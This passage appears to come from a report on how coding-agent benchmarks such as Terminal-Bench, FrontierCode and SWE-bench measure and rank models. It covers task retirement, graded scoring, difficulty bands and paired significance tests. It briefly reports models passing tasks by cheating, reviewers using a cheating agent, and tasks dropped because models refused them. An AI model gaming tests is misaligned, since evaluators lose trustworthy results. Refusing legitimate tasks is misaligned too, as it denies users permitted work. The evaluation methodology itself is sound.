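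Harder suites also tend to be smaller, because each task takes longer to build and run. By the square-root rule, a suite of 66 tasks with one attempt at each could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 17 points, compared with 6.3 points for 500 tasks. Terminal-Bench makes five attempts at each task, which reduces the effect of luck in individual runs. More attempts can't correct for an unusual selection of tasks, and the version 4.0 leaderboard's margins of about 3 points cover only the variation between runs.

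### Retiring solved tasks

Terminal-Bench now changes its suite continually instead of waiting to replace it. Contributors propose tasks. Reviewers check that the tests match the instructions, and they run leading agents on the tasks, along with an agent that tries to cheat. When Terminal-Bench moved from version 3.0 to 4.0 in August 2026, it removed eight of the 74 tasks and repaired 19. Only two of the eight had become too easy. The others had publicly available solutions, triggered refusals from models, or had quality or compatibility problems.

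Removing solved tasks does little to separate models. If every model passes two of the 74 tasks, removing those two lowers all the scores but increases a 10-point lead to only 10.3 points. The models stay in the same order and differ on the same number of tasks. Removing solved tasks saves money and makes the score better reflect how much remains unsolved, but new tasks are needed to learn more about which model is better.

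Terminal-Bench 4.0 added no tasks, but its top score has climbed quickly, from 44.5% for Fable 5, a model from June, to 67.2% for Kimi K3.1 Pro in late November. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* puts Gemini 4 Carbon second with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra third with 64.1%, so the top three are about 3 points apart. Version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks with updated tests. On that version, Snorkel AI lists a top score of 71.2% for the agent Copilot Fusion, with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 tied at 65.8%.

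### Raising the standard of success

Designers can also make a benchmark harder by raising the standard for an acceptable solution. FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, grades a patch by whether the project's maintainers would merge it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 projects. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, including writing its grading criteria.

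Some criteria are *blockers*, meaning that a maintainer would not merge a patch that failed them. They can cover speed or unnecessary changes as well as correctness. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score that also depends on criteria such as readability and style. Ordinary tests check some of the criteria, and a language model judges others. A language model can also adapt the tests to the function names a patch uses, which should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation` in pylint.

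One task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning in a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a multi-line warning and printed the rest the old way. The output was identical, but the patch failed a blocker because a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` would affect only the first line. The maintainer's concern is reasonable, though another maintainer might have merged the patch and asked for a small correction.

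Lu and colleagues chose to make tasks harder through criteria like this one, and their patches are smaller than those in some easier benchmarks. They report scores for the whole suite, for the 100 hardest tasks and for the 50 hardest. The three sets overlap, but subtraction gives approximate scores for separate thirds of the suite:

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easiest | 87% | 79% |
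| 50 in the middle | 55% | 28% |
| 50 hardest | 13% | 4% |

Opus 4.8 led Kimi K2.6 by 27 points in the middle third, but by only 8 and 10 points in the other two. Even with a demanding standard, the tasks of moderate difficulty for these models separated them best.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. Some of the new criteria test thoroughness. If the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code, for example, the model may have to find and fix the same bug elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score, 45.5%. Here are five of the eight models that Cognition scored on both versions:

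| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The eight scores span 27.8 points on version 2.0, up from 10.7 on version 1.1. The comparison doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the stricter standard, because the tasks also became larger and more varied. Outsiders can't easily check the criteria, since Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination.

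### Why a higher pass mark only moves the problem

New versions of a benchmark change both the tasks and the standard for passing. Dong and colleagues changed only the standard, using ALE-Bench, a suite of 40 contest problems. Contestants try to get the highest score they can on each problem, so a researcher can set the pass mark at any score and regrade the same runs.

Dong and colleagues found that contest scores separated the top ten models into three tiers. When they instead counted a run as a pass if it at least matched the median human contestant, all ten fell into one tier, and five models passed 39 of the 40 problems. Almost half of all runs beat the median human, but pass/fail grading doesn't record by how much.

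They then split the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later, and tried other ways of scoring them:

| Scoring method | Tiers in the earlier top ten | Tiers in the later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass mark that best separates the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Pass mark at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
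| Continuous score | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Raising the pass mark to the winner's score separates the later models a little, but 89% of the earlier models and 73% of the later ones then score zero on every problem. This is the same effect as in item response theory, where a task gives the most information about models with an even chance of passing it. A higher pass mark makes the task harder, which shifts the range of abilities it can measure but doesn't widen it.

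The continuous score separates both groups. With only 40 problems, the exact counts are uncertain, and Dong and colleagues are confident only that the later top ten have at least two tiers. The experiment also leaves out new tasks, which a real new version usually brings.

### How graded credit works

The continuous score measures how far a result has moved from a *baseline* towards a *reference*, such as an expert's solution:

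score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

Here J is the quantity being measured, J_base is its value for the baseline and J_ref is its value for the reference. The score can't go below 0 or above 3, and a result that fails the correctness checks gets 0. Suppose that the task is to speed up a program, and that an expert made it four times as fast:

| Speed compared with the original | Pass/fail grade, with the pass mark at the expert's speed | Graded score |
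|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 times | 1 | 1 |
| 16 times | 1 | 2 |
| 64 times | 1 | 3 |
| 256 times | 1 | 3 |

The logarithm follows from requiring that the score not depend on the unit of measurement and that two improvements in a row earn the sum of their separate credits, so doubling the speed twice earns twice as much as doubling it once. The logarithm also limits the influence of extreme results. Scores on one ALE-Bench problem range over four orders of magnitude, and taking the logarithm reduces the share of total credit that comes from 5% of the problems from 79% to 11%.

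Credit for results better than the reference matters most once models have reached the reference. When Dong and colleagues gave partial credit up to the median human's score but none beyond it, the later top ten models on ALE-Bench still fell into a single tier.

Graded credit doesn't always help. On MLE-bench, a suite of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail grades separated the top ten models into four tiers, while the graded score separated them into only three. Models rarely beat the reference, and a few extreme results made the graded score noisier. How a benchmark combines its grades also matters. The official score of SWE-fficiency, a suite about speeding up existing code, is an average dominated by failed tasks. That score puts all seven models in one tier, whereas pass/fail grades separate them into four.

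### Tasks with nothing to measure

Many coding tasks have no quantity to grade. Dong and colleagues found that the tests for 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (20%) compare a quantity with a threshold. One of these tasks is to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the running time, checks that it is below the limit, and discards it. In a sample of 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks, no test compared a quantity with a threshold. The sample is too small to rule out a few such tasks in the full suite, but most bug fixes have no natural measure beyond whether they work.

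To see how much information the thresholds hide, Dong and colleagues reran 13 of the 18 tasks with four models and had the tests print the quantity each threshold applies to. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass rate. On a task about speeding up an investment calculation, all their runs passed, but the median speed-up was 10.9-fold for Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two.

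That is a large difference on one task, but the quantities didn't produce a clear overall ranking. They separated four of the six pairs of models, while pass/fail grades separated three, and the extra result was borderline. Each model had only three attempts at each task. The printed quantities could also help detect cheating. Two runs by a fourth model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had passed by cheating, and both stood out in the figures.

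A designer could rewrite more tasks so that they are scored on a measured quantity, for example by asking for faster code instead of a bug fix, but the suite would then test different work. FrontierCode's scoring is a partial alternative for ordinary changes because patches that clear the blockers can still earn different amounts of credit, though a patch that meets every criterion can't score any higher.

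Cost can be measured on any task. The six top-tier agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that record their token use differed 7.3-fold in median tokens per run. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting cost separately from the score. A run can be cheaper because of lower prices or shorter answers rather than greater ability, and a score on ALE-Bench that combined performance with cost mostly ranked the models by cost.

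### Comparing scores across versions

When a benchmark changes, old and new scores are not directly comparable. On the Terminal-Bench 3.0 leaderboard, Fable 5 scored 34.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.6%. On version 4.0, Fable 5 scored 44.5% and led GPT-5.6 Sol, at 37.3%, by about 7 points.

Removing tasks explains little of Fable 5's gain. If Fable 5 had solved both of the saturated tasks and none of the other six the team removed, removing all eight would have raised its score to only 35.2%. The rest of the gain must come from the repairs, the new limits on time and computing power, or chance. Agents now have eight hours per task, and leading models rarely run out of time.

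Repairs had a similar effect in the previous generation. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, describes faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points. The rankings before and after the repairs had a correlation of 0.958, so the order stayed broadly the same, although agents close together in the ranking could still have swapped places.

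Running every old model on each new version would solve the problem, but it is expensive. One full run of Terminal-Bench 4.0 costs up to $9,600, and the 22 leaderboard entries with listed costs total about $80,000. Terminal-Bench reduces the work by using version numbers that show what must be repeated. A change to the first number, as from 3.0 to 4.0, means agents must attempt the affected tasks again. A change to the second, as from 4.0 to 4.1, means only the grading has changed, so the team can apply the new tests to saved answers.

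Models tested on different versions of a benchmark can also be compared on the tasks that both versions share, if the instructions, tests and resource limits have stayed the same. Terminal-Bench 4.0 left the instructions and tests unchanged for most of the tasks it kept, but it applied a new time limit to all of them, so earlier results aren't strictly comparable even on shared tasks. These comparisons also become less reliable over time as solutions spread online.

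Models tested on both versions of a benchmark can also be used to convert scores from one version to the other, but the conversion can be inaccurate. A straight line fitted to the eight models in Cognition's comparison would predict a FrontierCode 2.0 score of about 32% for SWE-2, which scored 23.9%. A model's results on the old version don't show how well it will meet requirements that only the new version tests.

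The method worked better when the type of task stayed the same. Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench into an old half and a harder new half, and reran only three reference agents to link the two halves. This was only 1 to 3 points less accurate than rerunning every old model.

For tasks scored on a measured quantity, such as running time, designers can also keep the reference points fixed. If a score of 1 means "as fast as the expert's 2026 solution" in every version of the benchmark, it keeps its meaning as models improve. Running times depend on the computer, so Dong and colleagues rerun the baseline and the expert's solution on the same machine as the model's answer and use only the ratios between the times.

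## How should the spread of difficulty be reported?

Companies often don't give readers enough detail to follow progress from one model to the next. Dong and colleagues surveyed 57 model cards, the documents companies publish with new models, covering seven companies' flagship models from 2024 to 2026. They counted a result as comparable with the previous flagship's only if both models were tested on the same subset of the same version of a benchmark with the same harness. Only a third of a card's results on agent benchmarks met that standard.

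Companies can have good reasons to change benchmarks, such as contamination, and Dong and colleagues don't attribute the turnover to any single cause. But switching suites usually changes the mix of difficulty too. Results for each difficulty band would at least let readers see whether a new model had improved on short tasks, long tasks or both.

### What companies and evaluators disclose

Google DeepMind's results table for Gemini 4 has one number per model for each benchmark, with no difficulty bands or margins of error. For example, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, it lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 59.1%, a gap of a third of one task.

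Some model cards name the harness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 54.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Terminus-2, a standard harness, and 62.2% with OpenAI's own harness, Codex. A reader who saw only one of these scores could misjudge the model by about eight points.

Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* is more detailed. Meta averaged 15 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, described the two tools its model could use, and listed five tasks whose tests it had repaired. But where other companies had published coding scores for their models, Meta used those scores, so the models didn't all run in the same harness. For LiveCodeBench Pro, Meta describes a single pass rate and no split by difficulty.

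Independent evaluators sometimes disclose more. Vals AI publishes SWE-bench Verified results for each time band, which revealed the reversal between Inkling Small and Claude Sonnet 5. Epoch AI doesn't split its results this way, but it states how many tasks it left out and why, how many tokens a model may use, and what share of the tasks it believes to be faulty.

### What a useful report contains

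Pass rates by difficulty mean little unless the reader knows how the tasks were labeled. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a suite of 300 command-line tasks in ten languages, labels each task by how often the six models it compares passed it in 30 combined attempts. A task is easy if at least two-thirds of the attempts passed, hard if fewer than a third did, and medium otherwise. The six models necessarily do badly on the hard tasks, because their own failures determined that label. Labels based on developers' time estimates avoid this problem. A single attempt can also change a label, since a task with 10 passes is medium and one with 9 is hard.

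A report should give the pass rate and number of tasks for each difficulty band. For the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues report results separately for 51 hard tasks. GPT-6 Astra and a Gemini model tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the hard ones and Gemini 30. The gap is 31 percentage points on the hard tasks but only 2.5 on the whole suite. Dan and colleagues chose the hard tasks partly from models' failures, so the gap is exaggerated if Gemini's failures were among them.

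With results for each task, readers can regroup the tasks, remove any later found to be broken, and test whether a lead could be luck. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a suite of about 100 tasks written by experts, reports every model's score on every task. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, differ by 40 points or more on 14 tasks. Opus 5.5 is ahead on eight of those and Astra on six, so the differences largely cancel out in an average. The hardest task is to add an export format to a compiler, and all seven models score between 2.3% and 2.7% on it. Such close scores suggest that every model gets the same small part right and fails the rest. That could mean the task is very hard, but it is also a reason to check the tests.

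A report should also list the tasks that the evaluator left out or believes to be broken. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers. If a model passed all 484 and would have failed the other 16, leaving out those 16 would raise its score by 3.2 points. The real effect is probably much smaller, since at least one model has solved 11 of the 16. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489.

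Epoch AI has estimated that 5% to 10% of the Verified tasks are faulty, which would put the ceiling on scores at 90% to 95%. Some models now score above that, so a ceiling is best reported as an estimate, along with a list of the tasks judged faulty. Faults are more common among long tasks, so the list should show each task's difficulty band.

The harness, the number of attempts and the budget can all affect the ranking. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) ran 12 models in three harnesses on a suite of automatically composed tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the most tasks in two of the harnesses, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 tied for first place in the third. The average pass rate on hard tasks rose from 7.4% with one attempt to 10.2% with four.

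Time limits can cause slow runs to fail. Dan and colleagues gave each run 50 minutes, and 78 of Gemini's runs reached the limit. In 65 of them, the patch at the deadline passed. The other 13 failed, and some might have passed with more time. Models with similar scores can also differ in cost. Among four leading agents that Dong and colleagues could not tell apart on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the median cost of a run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47.

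### A worked example

Suppose models C and D each attempt every task in a suite once. The suite has the same three time bands as SWE-bench Verified. A team wants to know which model would do better on its own work. According to its records, 20% of its tasks take under 15 minutes, 50% take 15 minutes to an hour, and 30% take longer.

| Estimated time | Tasks | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
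| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 186 (94.9% ± 3.1) | 178 (90.8% ± 4.0) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 215 (83.0% ± 4.6) | 207 (79.9% ± 4.9) |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 18 (40.0% ± 14.3) | 29 (64.4% ± 14.0) |
| Overall score | 500 | 419 (83.8% ± 3.2) | 414 (82.8% ± 3.3) |
| Score on the team's mix | | 72.5% ± 4.9 | 77.5% ± 4.9 |

The last row multiplies each band's pass rate by that band's share of the team's work. For Model C, this is

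0.2 × 94.9% + 0.5 × 83.0% + 0.3 × 40.0% = 72.5%

The team's mix is what Sun and colleagues call a target distribution. Model C leads by one point on the suite, but Model D leads by five on the team's mix.

Reweighting assumes that the suite's tasks in each band resemble the team's own. That is doubtful for the longest band because it has no upper limit. Nearly all the long tasks in SWE-bench Verified are estimated to take between one and four hours, while the team's long tasks might take days.

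The new score is also less certain than the old one because the 45 long tasks now carry 30% of the weight instead of 9%. Each long task counts about as much as six or seven short tasks, and together the long tasks account for about three-quarters of the statistical uncertainty in the last row.

### How wide should the intervals be?

The margins in the table come from the *standard error*, which estimates how much a pass rate would typically vary from one random set of tasks to another:

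SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. For 500 tasks and a pass rate of 80%, the interval is ±3.5 points. For 45 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, it is about ±15 points.

Repeated attempts don't increase n, the number of tasks. An evaluator should calculate the model's average on each task, take the standard deviation of those averages, and divide it by √n. Meta made 15 attempts at each of 500 tasks, so n is 500. Using all 7,500 runs as n would give a margin of only ±0.9 points at a pass rate of 80%.

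The formula also fails at the extremes. If a model passes all 45 long tasks, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did in Vals AI's results, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean the model never fails. An evaluator can instead report the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 6% for 45 passes out of 45.

The true margins could also be wider than the formula gives if tasks from the same project tend to succeed or fail together.

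### Why two models need a paired test

Model C's interval on the long tasks runs from about 26% to 54%, and Model D's from 50% to 78%. Both models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores, and the gap between them would change less than either score. The overlap between the intervals therefore doesn't establish that the difference could easily be luck.

A *paired test*, like the coin-toss comparison of the agents that solved 395 and 388 tasks, uses only the tasks on which the models had different results:

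| Estimated time | Only C passed | Only D passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 14 | 6 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 28 | 20 |
| Over 1 hour | 3 | 14 |
| All tasks | 45 | 40 |

If the models were equally good at long tasks, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3 would happen about 1.3% of the time. Multiplying that by three, to allow for testing three bands, still gives less than 5%, so Model D is probably better at long tasks.

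On the whole suite, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 40 would happen about two-thirds of the time by chance. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where b and c are the numbers of tasks that only one of the models passed. Here it gives Model C a lead of 1.0 ± 3.6 points. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give ±4.6.

Applying the same method within each band and then weighting the results gives Model D a lead of 5.0 ± 5.7 points on the team's mix. The team therefore has some reason to prefer Model D, but the lead falls just short of statistical significance. With twice as many long tasks and the same pattern of results, the margin of error would shrink to about ±4.5 points, and the lead would be significant.

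Pairing helps most when the same tasks tend to be hard for both models. The scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* have a correlation of 0.42. If the two models' scores vary by about the same amount, pairing narrows the margin of error on the difference between their average scores by about a quarter. Readers can't do this with only the two published averages, which is another reason to release results for each task.

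### What each format hides

A single average is the easiest format to compare, but it leaves out the most information. It doesn't show the 24-point gap between models C and D on the long tasks.

Bands show that gap but hide differences within a band. A task that takes 65 minutes and one that takes six hours both count as "over 1 hour", and a model might solve only the shorter kind. Bands also have arbitrary edges, so a 59-minute task and a 61-minute task fall in different bands.

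A curve of pass rate against difficulty avoids the edges between difficulty groups, but it needs a difficulty value for every task, and SWE-bench Verified's labels give only a range of times. A smooth curve can also hide how few tasks support part of it. For example, METR's 50% time horizon is read from a fitted curve, and a few failures on very easy tasks can shift it by hours. Marking each task along the axis and shading the uncertainty around the curve would show where there are few tasks and how uncertain the curve is.

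A fitted ability puts models that took different tasks on one scale, but it hides cases where one model is better at short tasks and another is better at long ones. The one-parameter model would give Model C a slightly higher ability than Model D because C passed more tasks, and it would wrongly predict that C was also slightly better at long tasks.

A fitted ability can also hide the conditions of the test. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on the StepFun model of the same name, gives a contest rating alongside raw accuracy on 53 Codeforces problems because the problems vary widely in difficulty. Based on answers written in C++, Step 3.5 Flash is rated 2489 and Gemini 3 Pro 2397. In Java, Gemini 3 Pro was ahead, with 81.6% of answers correct against 77.1% for Step 3.5 Flash.

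The most useful report would give the score for each difficulty band along with the average, and release the results for each task so readers can fit a curve or estimate ability themselves.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

*LiveCodeBench Pro* reported its first results, in June 2025, in three bands based on Codeforces ratings. It also gave each model a rating on the same scale, calculated from comparisons with human contestants. Here are the three models with the highest ratings:

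| Model | Easy (up to 2000) | Medium (2001 to 3000) | Hard (above 3000) | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |

An average, a breakdown by difficulty band and a rating could each give a reader a different impression of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. The percentages for the easy and medium bands are consistent with 71 problems in each. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 68 of the 142 problems and o3-mini solved 67, so an average over the two bands would show them almost tied. The separate bands show o3-mini ahead on easy problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead on medium ones, though only by five or six problems each time. The ratings put Gemini 2.5 Pro 215 points ahead.

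The ratings don't fully account for the band results either. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 2116 has a 66% chance of solving a problem rated 2000 and a 10% chance of solving one rated 2500. A pass rate of 53.5% on medium problems is higher than the formula predicts, unless most of the problems were near the bottom of the band.

All 20 models in the first results scored 0% on hard problems. Those scores couldn't distinguish between the models, but unlike the scores on easy problems, they showed how much remained unsolved.

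Scores have risen a lot since then. Gemini 3 Flash solved 92.1% of 89 easy problems and 60.7% of 56 medium ones, according to the *LiveCodeBench Pro* page of Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of evaluation software. The page gives standard errors of 2.9 and 6.6 points and the commands needed to repeat the runs. The easy and medium problems come from different quarters of 2025, so the two results aren't from a single set of problems.

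Small models now do well on easy problems too. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.0% on easy problems and 27.6% on medium ones for a model that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. The easy score is slightly above o4-mini-high's first result and the medium score is about half of it, although the problems were not the same. The paper's main results table has no row for hard problems.

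Results for stronger models are often reported as a single number. Google DeepMind gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a rating of 2887 on LiveCodeBench Pro, up from 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro. By the Elo formula, that increase would raise the chance of solving a problem rated 3000 from about 4% to 34%, so the scores of 0% on hard problems are probably out of date. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports an overall pass rate of 78.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, averaged over eight runs. Neither number shows how many hard problems the model solved.

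### Objections to reporting by band

An evaluator can publish results for small bands, despite their noise, by printing an interval beside each one. Model C's 40% on the long tasks could plausibly be anything from 26% to 54%, and readers may treat it as exact if it appears alone. Publishing only an average would make that uncertainty harder to see without reducing it. The evaluator can also merge bands that are too small to be useful, such as the band of three SWE-bench Verified tasks estimated at more than four hours.

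A second objection is that a company could choose bands to flatter its model. If Model C's maker merged the two longer bands into one called "over 15 minutes", Model C would score 76.6% there and Model D 77.6%, which would hide Model D's 24-point lead on the longest tasks. Leaving out a band could have a similar effect. A company could also choose a target mix that suits its model, since Model D scores higher on the team's mix and Model C scores higher on the suite's own.

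The best protection is to use the suite's published labels and to choose the bands and target mix before running the models. If the evaluator also releases results for each task, anyone can try other bands. But no rule about bands would prevent a company from choosing which suite to report.

The third objection is that publishing results for each task could make contamination worse. A list of passes and failures contains no solutions, and the solutions to SWE-bench tasks were on GitHub before the benchmark existed. But the list would show developers which tasks their models fail, and they could then train on similar ones. Full records of the runs are riskier because they may include correct patches.

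For a private suite, the designer could replace each task's name with an anonymous ID and publish only the ID, the difficulty band and each model's results. Outsiders could then check the averages and run paired tests. They could not judge whether a failed task was hard or broken, so the designer could publish the full tasks after removing them from the suite.
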